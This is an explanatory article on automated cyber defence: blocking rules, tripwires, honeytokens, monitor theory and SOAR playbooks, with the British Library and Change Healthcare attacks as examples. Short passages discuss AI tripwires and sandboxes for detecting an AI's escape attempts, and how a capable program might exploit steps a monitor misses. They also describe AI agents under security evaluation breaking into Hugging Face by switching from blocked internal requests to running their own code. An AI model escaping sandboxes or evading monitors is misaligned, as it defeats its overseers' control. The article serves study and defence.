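# Automated cyber defence by rules and playbooks fixed in advance

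## Three ways to decide how to respond to an attack

Automated cyber defence uses software to act against a computer intrusion without waiting for a person to approve each step. A phone that locks after too many wrong codes is a small example. The manufacturer chose the condition and the action in advance, and the phone's code only checks the condition and carries out the action. Security staff protect company and government networks in much the same way, with rules that block traffic, cut off machines or shut accounts when some condition holds. Such a defence is called a fixed response because people decide its trigger and action before the attack, and code that does not choose between goals carries it out. Usually, someone with the authority to do so has also approved the action in advance, which is known as pre-authorization. The alternatives are to let a person choose the action once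 the attack has begun or to leave the choice to an AI agent, a program that plans and acts in pursuit of a goal.

### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same few stages. The intruder gains a foothold, collects passwords or other credentials that give access to more systems, spreads from machine to machine (lateral movement), and then copies data, encrypts it for ransom or destroys it. Google's security firm Mandiant traced 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploited software flaws, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that another 9% began with stolen credentials.

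The October 2023 ransomware attack on the British Library, the UK's national library, is a useful example because the Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) gives clock times for most of the stages. The earliest trace of an outsider on the network dates from 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, on a server that contractors and IT staff used to log in remotely. The server did not require multifactor authentication, a second check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone. The Library thinks the gang most likely had the credentials of a privileged account, but the attackers destroyed too much evidence for anyone to be sure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said more directly in its *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multifactor authentication.

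Three minutes after that first trace, the intruder began to move around the network. At 00:21 the Library's monitoring system automatically blocked the suspect activity, and at 01:15 the IT security manager received an alert. The manager extended the block past its preset expiry, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the activity log. At 07:00 the matter went to the infrastructure team, who checked the logs in detail, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account later that day.

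At 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, about two days after the automatic block, 440 gigabytes of data left the network. Nobody at the Library treated it as a major incident until 07:35, when a member of the technology team could not get onto the network. By then the gang had encrypted or destroyed much of the server estate. The Library now believes that Wednesday night's intrusion was reconnaissance for the main attack. Because the exact point of entry remains unknown, it is unclear whether the gang got back in through the unblocked account.

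A response could have intervened at several points in this attack. One did at 00:21, after the spread had started but before any known damage. A rule that stopped very large outbound transfers in the middle of the night might have intervened again on the Saturday. During encryption, the last stage, security software on the Library's laptops and desktops stopped the attack, but older software on the servers could not.

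Criminals took a similar route into Change Healthcare, a large US processor of medical claims, in February 2024. Witty (2024), chief executive of its parent company, told Congress that they used compromised credentials on a remote-access portal that also lacked multifactor authentication, then spread through its systems and took data. They deployed the ransomware nine days after first logging in.

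### Detection and response

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates detection from response. Detection is finding and analysing possible attacks. Response is whatever the organisation then does about an attack it has found. An alert, which links the two, is a signal from a detection system that an event, such as a login or a file transfer, may be part of an attack. Most events are harmless, and so are many of those that set off alerts.

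In larger organisations this work falls to a security operations centre, or SOC. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a SOC's main tool is usually software that collects logs from across the network, correlates them, checks them against rules and issues alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, working out which are real and which are urgent. There are generally so many signs of possible trouble that Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to filter them automatically before anyone looks at them.

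An organisation can detect an attack without being ready to respond to it. In September 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published lessons from an intrusion at another federal agency. That agency's detection software had raised alerts, but staff had not reviewed them continuously, and the agency had never practised its incident response plan.

Much of the early response is containment, which means cutting off a machine, account or network segment so that the intruder cannot spread from it. Repair and recovery come later and take far longer. Only a few actions are common, and each does some harm if the alert is a false alarm.

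- Block an address. A firewall drops traffic to or from a given internet address. This is cheap and easy to undo, and an attacker can often come back from another address.
- Disable an account. Nobody can log in with it any more, its rightful owner included. A session that is already open may carry on unless the software ends that too.
- Isolate a machine. The machine loses its connections to the rest of the network, or moves to a separate network where staff can clean it. Whoever was working on it stops working.
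- Revoke a key. Programs log in to one another with keys and tokens, long strings that serve as passwords. Revoking one makes a stolen copy worthless and breaks every legitimate program that relied on it. Thieves value these strings: Kutscher describes attackers taking them from software suppliers and using them to enter the suppliers' customers' systems.
- Shut a service down. An entire application, such as a payment system or a booking site, goes offline for everybody.

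Shutting down a critical service can do more harm than a small intrusion, and Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may keep that decision for itself.

### When the choice is made

Any of these actions can be chosen in three ways, which differ in when the choice is made. A person can choose after the alert, people can choose before the attack, or an AI agent can choose during the attack.

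Suppose a payroll clerk's account logs in with the correct password at 02:10 on a Sunday, from a country where she has never worked. Within two minutes, the account has tried to open thirty file servers she does not normally use. The detection software raises an alert.

In the first arrangement, the alert joins a queue. An analyst opens it, searches for related events, checks the address against lists of known attackers and perhaps tries to find out whether the clerk is on holiday. In Computer Weekly's *Changes needed for SOCs and CSIRTs, claims Dutch research institute*, Richard Kerkdijk of the research institute TNO says that this work takes time even for familiar threats with a standard procedure. He adds that many SOCs have little or no mandate to change the infrastructure themselves. In such a SOC, an analyst who decides to disable the account must file a request with the team that runs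 it. This arrangement is slow, but it lets the analyst use judgment. She may learn that the clerk really is abroad and is finishing the month's payroll, or notice that the intruder has already taken a second account. She may even wait and watch to learn what the intruder is after. Nelson and colleagues recognise that strategy and warn that it can be dangerous, because an attacker under observation can still reach other systems.

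In the second arrangement, the heads of security and payroll made the decision months earlier. They agreed that if any account logs in from a new country and tries more than ten unfamiliar servers within five minutes, software should disable the account, end its sessions and notify an analyst. The clerk's account meets these conditions at about 02:11, and the software disables it seconds later. If the clerk herself was logging in, she cannot run the payroll until somebody answers the phone. If it was an intruder who had already copied an administrator's password from one of the servers, he still has access, even though the rule worked as intended. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider this kind of automatic containment, and to consider authorising outside parties such as internet providers to contain some attacks for them. They also want staff to remain able to choose containment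 actions manually.

In the third arrangement, an autonomous defender, which is an AI agent, chooses its own defensive actions during the attack. The company has given it access to the logs, control over accounts and machines, and an aim, such as stopping intruders from spreading while keeping payroll running. The agent disables the clerk's account. A minute later it finds an administrator's account making the same odd connections from one of the thirty servers. It isolates that server but leaves the administrator's account active because the payroll software depends on it. Nobody planned that sequence beforehand or approved it at the time. The agent may have done what the analyst would have done with an hour to think, or it may have misread an administrator's routine work and taken down a server that the company needed.

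Whether a system uses AI does not determine which arrangement it follows. A detector that learned from past attacks to score logins for suspicion can trigger a fixed response, provided that people set the threshold and the action in advance. An organisation can also combine arrangements. At the British Library, a fixed response ran first, and people then took over and reversed it.

### Speed and adaptation

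A defence may need speed, to act within seconds of an alert, and adaptation, to choose a new action when the old one fails. People who argue for AI defenders often don't distinguish between the two, because an agent is expected to provide both.

An analyst who takes ten minutes to read an alert cannot stop the fastest intruders at the first machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measures breakout time, the gap between an intruder's first access and the first move to another system. In criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now tends to install the second group's tools during the break-in.

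Fixed responses meet this need without any AI agent, but they can't start until the intrusion is detected. The British Library's automatic block came 49 minutes after the intruder's first movement. Saving a few minutes after the alert also matters little when the intruder has already been inside for weeks or months. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside before anyone notices, was 14 days in 2025, and 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Koreans working undercover as IT staff.

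It is harder to write rules in advance that adapt to an attacker. An intruder who loses one account can try another, and one whose address stops working can rent a new one. Kutscher reports that attackers now change their infrastructure so quickly that fixed lists of known bad addresses and files are no longer enough by themselves. He also reports that two families of malware, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, query AI language models while they run to evade detection. Still, he judges that the great majority of successful intrusions in 2025 came from ordinary human and systemic failures. That judgment predates July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

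A fixed response can contain branches. The payroll company could have added a second step to its rule, to isolate the server the connections come from if they continue from another account. People would still have chosen this step in advance, though it might look improvised to the intruder, and it would cover only a failure they foresaw.

A defence that can adapt may still adapt badly. At the British Library, the fixed response stopped the activity it was aimed at, which gave staff most of a working day to decide what to do next. After looking carefully, they lifted the block. An agent reading the same logs might have noticed more, or it might have reached the same conclusion and lifted the block by 00:22.

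People can adapt but are slow, while fixed responses are fast but can adapt only in ways their writers foresaw. The two work well together against slow attacks, because the fixed response can contain the intruder while people decide what to do next. The case for an autonomous defender is strongest against attacks that are both fast and inventive, where the first action fails, a second is needed before anyone can take over, and nobody specified the right one in advance.

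### Whether defenders need agents too

There are reasons to avoid deploying such a defender if something simpler will do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that the danger grows with the agent's abilities. To match a skilled attacker, an autonomous defender would need considerable ability and the authority to lock people out of their own network.

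As an alternative, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and report its own uncertainty without pursuing any outcome. It is one design for a predictor, an AI that answers questions about what is likely and does not act. They mainly intend it for scientific research, checking other AIs' actions and making AI development safer, but a security team could also put questions to a predictor. Before any attack, the team might ask what an intruder would probably do after losing the clerk's account, then use the answer to write the next branch of the rule.

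If some developers build AI agents that attack, defenders do not need agents of their own just to respond quickly, because fixed responses can do that. It is less clear whether fixed responses are enough against an attacker that adapts. That depends on how many of the attacker's next moves people can foresee, with or without a predictor's help, and how much damage the unforeseen moves can do before a person steps in.

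## Blocking rules and tripwires

The simplest fixed responses have one condition and one action, and most are either blocking rules or tripwires. A blocking rule, also called an intrusion prevention rule, applies where there is plenty of legitimate activity, such as a company's internet connection, and stops whatever matches its condition. A tripwire is placed where no legitimate activity should occur, such as on an unused account, so any contact with it is evidence of an intruder.

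### Inside a blocking rule

*How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) describes Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with a list of rules, as the de facto standard for this work. Security staff can send Suricata a copy of the traffic, but then it can only raise alerts, because the original packets (the small units in which data crosses a network) have already gone on to their destination. If they instead install it in line, so that every packet passes through it, it can also discard packets before they arrive.

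Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, divide a rule into a header and a set of options. The header contains the action and a description of the traffic the rule applies to. The options contain the content to match, plus notes for whoever reads the log. Suppose the payroll company has a web page for changing salaries, which staff should open only from the office. In simplified notation, a rule to protect it might read:

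```
ACTION    drop
TRAFFIC   web requests, from the internet, to our web servers
MATCH     requested address contains "/payroll-admin"
NOTE      outside request for the salary page, rule version 3
```

When the clerk opens the salary page from her desk, her request goes through because it comes from inside the company and so does not fit the traffic line. A stranger's request for the company's home page fits the traffic line but not the match line, so it also goes through. If the stranger asks for the salary page, the request fits both lines. Suricata discards it and logs the note, and the web server never receives the request. Suricata would also block the clerk if she tried to open the page from a hotel.

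Real rules are not much longer. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) print one that raises an alert when someone requests the administrator page of ColdFusion, a product for building websites. Most of its false alarms concerned servers that did not run ColdFusion. The alert also does not show whether the server let the visitor in. Teuwen and Zambon propose matching on the server's reply as well, since a success status code suggests that the visitor got access.

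That would make a better alert, but it is less useful for blocking, because the request has already arrived by the time the server replies. An in-line rule could still hold back the reply and keep the page's contents from the visitor, but it could not undo a command that the request carried. Blocking rules often have to rely on weaker evidence than the best alerts do, because they have to act earlier.

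A condition can also depend on earlier events. Suricata can count matches and act only when the count exceeds a set number, or it can mark a connection when one event occurs and check for the mark later. Each of these is still a single condition, but Suricata has to keep a record of earlier events to check it.

### Forbidden, permitted and unusual

The salary-page rule belongs to a forbidden list, which blocks only what is on it, while a permitted list blocks everything that is not on it. Anomaly detection compares activity with a record of what is normal and flags departures from it. The three approaches differ most when an attack is new.

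A forbidden list can stop a new attack only if the attack reuses something from an old one, as some do. Zeus, an old family of malware, found its controllers by looking up long, random-looking domain names, and somebody wrote a rule that matched the general shape of those names. Teuwen and Zambon found that the rule, last updated in 2014, was still helping to detect infections years later. The infection they traced came from different malware that used a similar trick.

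A permitted list can stop a new attack without anyone recognising it, as long as the attack needs something that isn't on the list. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, as the security company Elastic recounts it, an AI agent first tried to make Hugging Face's dataset software fetch data from an internal address of the cloud provider. The software had a list of permitted addresses, and the attempts failed. The agent then switched to reading files on the machine itself and running its own code there, which a list of addresses does nothing to prevent. A permitted list also needs upkeep, because each new supplier or program stays blocked until somebody adds it.

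Anomaly detection can catch a new attack if the attack causes unusual activity, such as the payroll clerk's login at 02:10 from a new country. An intruder who works office hours from the clerk's own laptop might cause none. Plenty of harmless activity is also unusual, and Teuwen and Zambon warn that it is notoriously difficult to estimate how rare a harmless behaviour is. One rule they examined flags outgoing web requests that carry the default label of a common programming toolkit, because some malware never changes the label. Some ordinary programs also keep the default label, and each one sets off an alert with every request it sends. If the action were "drop" instead of "alert", the rule would break those programs.

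After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic published a list matching its existing rules to each stage of the attack. The list is weak evidence that the rules would have stopped any of it, because Elastic made the matches afterwards, working from public descriptions and replaying the attack with mock data. Elastic does not claim complete coverage. The list also doesn't show whether a rule would have fired in time, whether staff would have had it switched on, or how many other alerts would have surrounded it. Records of what rules did in working networks, before anyone knew which attacks were coming, are better evidence.

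### Rule sets in working networks

Vermeer and colleagues studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. Its roughly 130,000 rules, some bought and some its own, produced more than 62 million alerts between 2009 and 2018. About 0.5% of the rules caused over 80% of the alerts, and 85% of the rules never fired. The 85% may be too high, because the rule records run to 2021 and include rules added after the alert data ends. The company's analysts thought 1.2% of the alerts were worth a closer look. Of the incidents they then investigated, 16% were false alarms and 9% carried a significant risk to the client.

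Teuwen and Zambon found the same imbalance at another monitoring company, in 390 days of data from two of its largest clients. The company had around 290,000 rules and treated about 9,000 of them as background information only. 791 of the others fired. The full set produced about 30 million alerts in a period with 42 confirmed incidents, defined as attacks in which at least one step succeeded.

The same data give reason for caution about deleting the silent rules. Rules no more than a week old helped to detect seven of the 42 incidents, and in four of those nothing else did. Another ten incidents came to light only through rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. A rule that never fires does little harm, and nobody can tell in advance which old rule will detect an incident.

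In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were connected with a successful attack, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was supposed to match but the activity was legitimate. The centre runs an unusually open network, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

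Failed attacks and benign triggers are both noise to an analyst, but blocking them has very different effects. Blocking the source of a failed attack usually harms nobody and saves an analyst from reading about it. Since 2020 the centre's router has automatically blocked the addresses behind some of the centre's alerts. Blocking a benign trigger stops somebody's legitimate work, even though the rule did what its writer intended. A rule with a poor record as an alert could therefore be a good blocking rule if most of its alerts come from failed attacks.

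Yang and colleagues also found that the network alerts could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Some of what an intruder does inside a machine never crosses the network in a recognisable form.

Organisations also write rules that match log entries, such as a record that a program has started. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced the histories of 6,859 such rules in two public collections. People had revised the detection logic of about 56% of them. Between a quarter and a third of rules alternated between revisions that widened what they caught and revisions that cut false alarms.

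The cuts tend to stay. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, one of the collections, and counted exclusions, which are clauses that tell a rule to ignore some harmless case. One Sigma rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks from a Windows computer. Upgrades of Microsoft's own antivirus software delete and recreate such tasks, so a maintainer added a clause to ignore deletions by machine accounts rather than people's accounts. The fix was sensible, but the rule sets no date to reconsider it. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and the paper estimates that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only cover for some attack technique. False alarms force maintainers to add exclusions, but nobody is responsible for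 removing them, and an attacker who reads the rule can look for a way to fit the exclusion.

Any defence fixed in advance depends heavily on how well people write its rules. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi ran workshops in which 60 people, mostly master's students in security, wrote Suricata rules for several attack scenarios, and three professionals did the same exercise. Participants could test their rules against a few samples of traffic, and the organisers also ran hidden tests with newer or rarer versions of the same attack. The participants produced 3,146 valid rules, but many had trouble writing rules that worked beyond the samples they could see. Experience made surprisingly little difference, although three professionals are too few to settle that. The participants may have lacked examples more than skill. If so, a predictor that could suggest plausible variants of an attack would help.

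### Tripwires

The less often innocent people cause an event, the more strongly it points to an intruder. Clerks sometimes log in from abroad, but nobody innocent logs in to a decoy account that the security team created and never gave to anyone. A login to this kind of tripwire is therefore strong evidence on its own, while a blocking rule may need several conditions to be half as reliable. A tripwire works however the intruder got in, so it can catch someone whose methods are completely new, but only if they touch it.

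Legitimate users and software rarely touch a decoy file, but it can happen. Backup software reads every file it can reach, including decoys, and employees sometimes open files out of curiosity. A careful defender chooses a trigger that routine software won't set off. For example, the alarm can go off when someone tries to log in with a fake password, rather than when something opens the file that contains it.

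Tripwires take their name from Tripwire, a program for Unix computers that Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University first released in November 1992, after a run of break-ins on the internet. Intruders often replace system programs with altered copies so that they can return later. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes how the program finds such changes. An administrator lists the files that matter and the kinds of change to look for in each. While the machine is known to be clean, Tripwire computes a fingerprint of each file, a short number that depends on the file's whole contents, and the administrator stores the fingerprints on a disk that nobody can write to over the network. Tripwire later recomputes the fingerprints and reports any that differ.

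Checking files by their fingerprints works only if an intruder can't alter a file and keep its fingerprint. An ordinary workstation of the time needed 0.42 seconds to forge a match for the login program's 16-bit fingerprint, and four hours for a 32-bit one. Kim and Spafford ran 130 workstations for several weeks against a 128-bit fingerprint and found no match.

Tripwire's name was inspired by "trap files", which nobody needs to open and which are placed so that a change in the recorded time of last access reveals a snooper. These are tripwires in the strict sense. Most of what Tripwire does doesn't fit that sense, because administrators have good reasons to change system files. Early users reported that it had detected intruders, but also unannounced updates by colleagues and, in one case, a failing disk.

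Kim and Spafford designed Tripwire only to report file changes. A rival program, ATP, could automatically take ownership of a changed file and lock everyone out of it. Kim and Spafford saw that this could be useful, but warned that a response might be badly written or triggered by accident, and that an attacker might use it to deny service to everyone else. For instance, an intruder who altered the login program might trigger a lock that prevented anyone from logging in.

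A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or key that serves as a tripwire. A defender might leave a realistic key to the company's cloud storage in a settings file on a server. The key opens nothing and no program uses it, so an attempt to log in with it is almost certainly malicious. The log will often show where the attempt came from. Software can then isolate the server that held the key, since someone has evidently read its files. The defender gets no warning until the intruder tries the key, which may be days after the theft or never.

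A decoy service, or honeypot, applies the idea to a whole machine. It might look like a database or a shared drive, but no employee or program has a reason to use it. Infected computers scan the internet constantly, so a connection to a decoy that faces the internet is evidence of little more than scanning. A connection to a decoy inside the network suggests that someone has already broken in and is looking around. An intruder trying thirty file servers, as in the payroll example, would have a fair chance of hitting a decoy.

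The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a mechanism that automatically detects a powerful AI system's attempts to escape or break its constraints and reacts, for example by shutting the system down. This is a fixed response in the sense used here, though it monitors the defender's own system. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, objects that a tripwire only stalls a dangerous AI and doesn't give anyone a safe way to use it.

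Later proposals more closely resemble a decoy. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests running an AI in an inner sandbox, a confined environment that is deliberately weak. An AI with nearly dangerous abilities could break out, which would lead to shutdown. The design depends on giving the AI the goal of being shut down. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, also proposes this goal as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. In AI policy, "tripwire" has a looser meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for a level of AI capability at which a developer has promised to take some precaution, and people carry out the response.

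### Borderline cases

Many websites lock an account after five wrong passwords. This is a fixed response because the operator chose both the number and the action beforehand. It is best classed as a blocking rule with a counter, not a tripwire, because people often forget their passwords. Anyone who knows a username can lock its owner out by typing five wrong passwords, which is the weakness that worried Kim and Spafford.

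A rate limit caps how often something may happen. For example, it may allow 20 login attempts a minute from one address and refuse any more, whoever makes them. The limit applies whether or not anyone suspects an attack, and it may affect busy, harmless programs every day. It still counts as a fixed response, because code refuses the excess on terms that people set in advance. Its mistakes do little harm, since an innocent user only has to wait a minute.

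A honeytoken that only sends an email is a tripwire without a fixed response. The trigger is excellent, but the defence begins only when somebody reads the message and decides what to do. At the British Library, relying on an email alone would have left the first intruder free for another 54 minutes. Having the trigger also disable the account that touched the token gives the tripwire a fixed response.

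### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Some policies cannot be enforced by any blocking rule, however well written. Schneider (2000) proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* for mechanisms that monitor a program's steps as it runs and can stop it when it is about to break a policy. These mechanisms include firewalls and most operating system access controls.

Here σ is one complete run of the program, and P(σ) means that σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only policies that meet three conditions.

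- It judges each run on its own. The program complies if P(σ) is true of every run σ it can produce.
- Nothing later can make up for a violation. If P is false of a finite run τ, it is false of every run that begins with τ.
- Every violation shows up at some definite point. If P(σ) is false, there is a number *i* such that P is already false of the first *i* steps of σ.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, they have the form "this bad thing never happens".

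Schneider's example of an enforceable policy is that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and starts in the first. Suppose the program tries to send a message, read a file and send another message. The monitor allows the first message and stays in its starting state, then allows the read and moves to "file read". That state has no permitted move for sending, so the monitor halts the program before the second message leaves. The policy meets all three conditions because each run can be judged on its own, no later step can undo a violation, and the violation happens at a particular step.

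A monitor cannot enforce the policy that every customer who pays eventually receives the service. If nothing has arrived ten or even a thousand steps after payment, the policy has not yet been violated, because the service might come at the next step. The monitor therefore never has grounds to step in, and halting the program would only ensure that the customer never gets anything. The most a monitor can do is forbid the seller to do anything except deliver once the money has arrived, but a seller who stops altogether does not break that rule.

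A monitor that can only halt programs can't enforce a deadline such as "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the payroll system." The deadline is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting a program doesn't stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

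Information leaks are hard to detect for a different reason. A message leaks the contents of a salary file if different salaries would have produced a different message. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs of the program, and the monitor has only one. It can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as no messages after reading a file, but this also stops programs that read something harmless and send something unrelated. Some false alarms come from this substitution, and a better-written rule would not remove them.

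Even for an enforceable policy, Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. A rule against sending messages, for example, has to cover every way the program can send one, including obscure ways. The same assumptions apply to Bostrom's tripwires, where the program might be clever enough to look for steps the monitor misses. An AI agent in charge of the monitor would face the same limit on what it could enforce if it could only observe one run and halt it.

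The limit matters to a defender because a monitor that stops everything never breaks a safety property. A company that isolated all its machines would satisfy every blocking rule, but it couldn't pay its staff. Blocking rules can guarantee that the salary page never answers a request from outside, but not that the payroll runs on Friday. That requires a response that does more than stop things, such as starting a spare server or giving the clerk a new account after disabling the old one. Later theorists have shown that monitors able to insert actions as well as suppress them can enforce some policies that Schneider's monitors cannot. People can also write these inserted actions in advance, though such responses usually need more than one step.

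## Response playbooks

A playbook is a written sequence of response steps, with branches and approval points, that software can execute. A blocking rule acts as soon as its condition is met, but a playbook can include steps between the alert and the action. These may include looking up who owns an account, following different branches for an employee on a business trip and a stranger, or waiting for a person's approval. A playbook may also include steps for undoing the action. The steps that software carries out by itself are still a fixed response, but at an approval point a person makes part of the choice during the attack.

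The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, trace the name to the research firm Gartner in 2017. A SOC's log-collecting software mainly gathers and searches data, while SOAR software also connects to the firewall, account directory, ticketing system and other tools, and can run one playbook across all of them. *Designing Security Automation Playbooks* (2023), a guide from Cisco, which sells SOAR software, divides a typical playbook into five phases: receiving the alert, sorting out false alarms, gathering context, containment and reporting.

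### A playbook for a stolen account

Suppose the payroll company replaces its single rule with a playbook but keeps the same trigger, a login from a new country followed by a burst of connections to unfamiliar servers.

| Step | What happens | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software opens a case and copies the login records and the list of open sessions. | No |
| 2 | It looks up the clerk's travel plans, the device in use and the account's privileges. | No |
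| 3 | If she has registered a trip to that country and is using her company laptop, it demands a fresh login with a second check. If that succeeds, it skips to step 8. | No |
| 4 | Otherwise it disables the account and ends its sessions. | No |
| 5 | It checks that no session has survived. If one has, it blocks the address the session comes from. | No |
| 6 | It searches for other accounts making similar connections from the same address or from the servers already reached, and disables any that belong to ordinary staff. | No |
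| 7 | If it finds an administrator's account, it asks the on-call analyst for permission to disable it. After five minutes without an answer, it restricts the account to the payroll server and phones the head of security. | Yes, for up to five minutes |
| 8 | An analyst phones the clerk and finds out whether she made the login. | Yes |
| 9 | Once the analyst approves, software issues a new password, reopens the account and removes the temporary blocks. | Yes |
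| 10 | It files a report of what ran, when, and who approved it. | No |

If the clerk really is abroad and has registered her trip, she has to log in again and take a phone call. Under the single rule, she would have lost her account.

Suppose an intruder has the clerk's password and has already copied an administrator's password from one of the servers. The first five steps take seconds and shut him out of the clerk's account at about 02:11, much as the single rule did. Step 6 then detects the administrator's account making the same odd connections. The payroll software depends on that account, so the company allows only a person to disable the account. If the analyst answers her phone, the intruder might lose his second account by 02:13. If she is asleep, the playbook confines him to the payroll server at about 02:16, which keeps payroll running but leaves him on the company's most critical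 server.

The playbook has no branch for a stolen program key. If the intruder also took one, every step could succeed and he would still have a way in.

Gathering context makes the response more accurate, but it takes time, and Cisco warns that the information a playbook needs is often missing or incomplete. Someone has to decide in advance whether the software should treat the clerk as travelling or at home if the travel calendar doesn't respond. Context from past cases can also mislead. In one of Cisco's examples, a playbook automatically closes an alert if analysts marked similar ones as false alarms in recent days, which cut one customer's alerts from more than 200 to a little over 20. The same step would also close an alert about an intruder whose activity resembled a recent false alarm.

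### Approval and rollback

Cisco points out that a person asked for approval may accept, refuse or not answer in time. The playbook's writer has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If the playbook does nothing, an intruder gains from attacking at night. If it goes ahead, the approval point only gives somebody a chance to object. The payroll company compromises by running a weaker action without permission while the stronger one waits for approval. Where to put approval points depends on whether a mistaken action or a late one would do more harm.

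Rollback means undoing a response that turned out to be wrong or is no longer needed. To restore the earlier state correctly, the software must record it before responding. If the firewall blocked an address before the incident, removing "the block" at step 9 would leave the company less protected than it was. Some effects can't be rolled back, such as the loss of unsaved work when the software ends a session. Rolling back too early can also let the intruder in again, which is a reason to put an approval point before rollback. At the British Library, a person did approve the rollback, after checks had found nothing.

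A playbook can also be interrupted partway through. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for school and university networks that handles this case. If the system crashes while changing the firewall, on restarting it compares its records with the firewall instead of running the playbook again, which might create duplicate rules. If the expected rule is there, it closes the incident. If not, it holds the incident for a person. The system also sets an expiry time on its blocks and checks a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives and again just before acting. It records an administrator's approval separately from the technical result, since an approved action may still fail.

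### The machine-readable form

A playbook can be a page of instructions, a flowchart or code. SOAR products have tended to store playbooks in their own formats, which makes the playbooks hard to exchange. In November 2023 the standards body OASIS published a common format, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*. CACAO stands for Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations.

A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that lists steps and the order in which they run. Steps come in eight types. Two mark the start and the end, one carries out commands, one runs another playbook, and one starts several branches at once. The other three are an if-then choice, a loop that repeats while a condition holds, and a switch that picks one of several branches based on a stored value.

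None of the eight is an approval step, but a writer can build one. A command may be an instruction to a machine, or it may be "manual", meaning that a person should carry it out. In simplified notation, the request in step 7 might read:

```
STEP         ask about the administrator's account
COMMAND      manual: "May we disable this account? Yes or no"
DONE BY      on-call analyst
TIME LIMIT   300,000 milliseconds
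IF DONE      go to the switch that reads the answer
IF FAILED    restrict the account to the payroll server
```

The switch then has one branch for "yes" and another for "no". If the analyst doesn't answer within five minutes, the step counts as failed, and the software follows the last line. CACAO calls whoever or whatever carries out a command an "agent", so the analyst and a firewall are both agents. The term doesn't refer to AI agents here.

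The format also lets writers name an owner for each step and sign the file digitally, so the recipient can tell whether anyone has altered it. OASIS advises writers to include rollback for steps that run in parallel, in case one fails. It says most shared playbooks will need some modification before another organisation can run them, because the recipient has different tools and permissions.

CACAO sets a format for writing playbooks but barely covers what an organisation should have ready before it runs one. NIST's incident guide addresses that preparation. Its third revision, by Nelson and colleagues, replaced the 2012 edition in April 2025. NIST (2025) aims to build incident response into an organisation's overall management of cybersecurity risk, and says that all six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) matter to incident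 response. The stolen-account playbook shows why responding depends on the other functions. Step 7 works only if someone has decided who may disable an administrator's account (govern) and the company knows that its payroll software depends on that account (identify).

### Playbooks in use

*Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024) examines what organisations put in their playbooks. The researchers collected 1,221 published playbooks from 14 sources, including SOAR vendors, CISA and open-source projects. They also surveyed 147 people who work in security and interviewed nine. The study is part of Schlette's doctoral dissertation, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023).

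The playbooks published by vendors had a median of ten steps, and about 97% of the steps ran without a person. Only 5.5% of the steps acted against a threat, for example by blocking an address or resetting a password. The rest looked up information, reformatted data, updated tickets or determined which step came next.

The playbooks that organisations write for themselves are different. In the survey, about 77% of respondents who use playbooks had some in plain text, and 39% had some in code. The most common reason for having playbooks was documentation, at 80%, compared with 53% for automation. Many playbooks are therefore instructions for people. Responding to an attack this way is still slow because a person has to act after the alert, but a playbook makes the response more consistent. The median playbook for a stolen account had nine steps, but the number varied widely.

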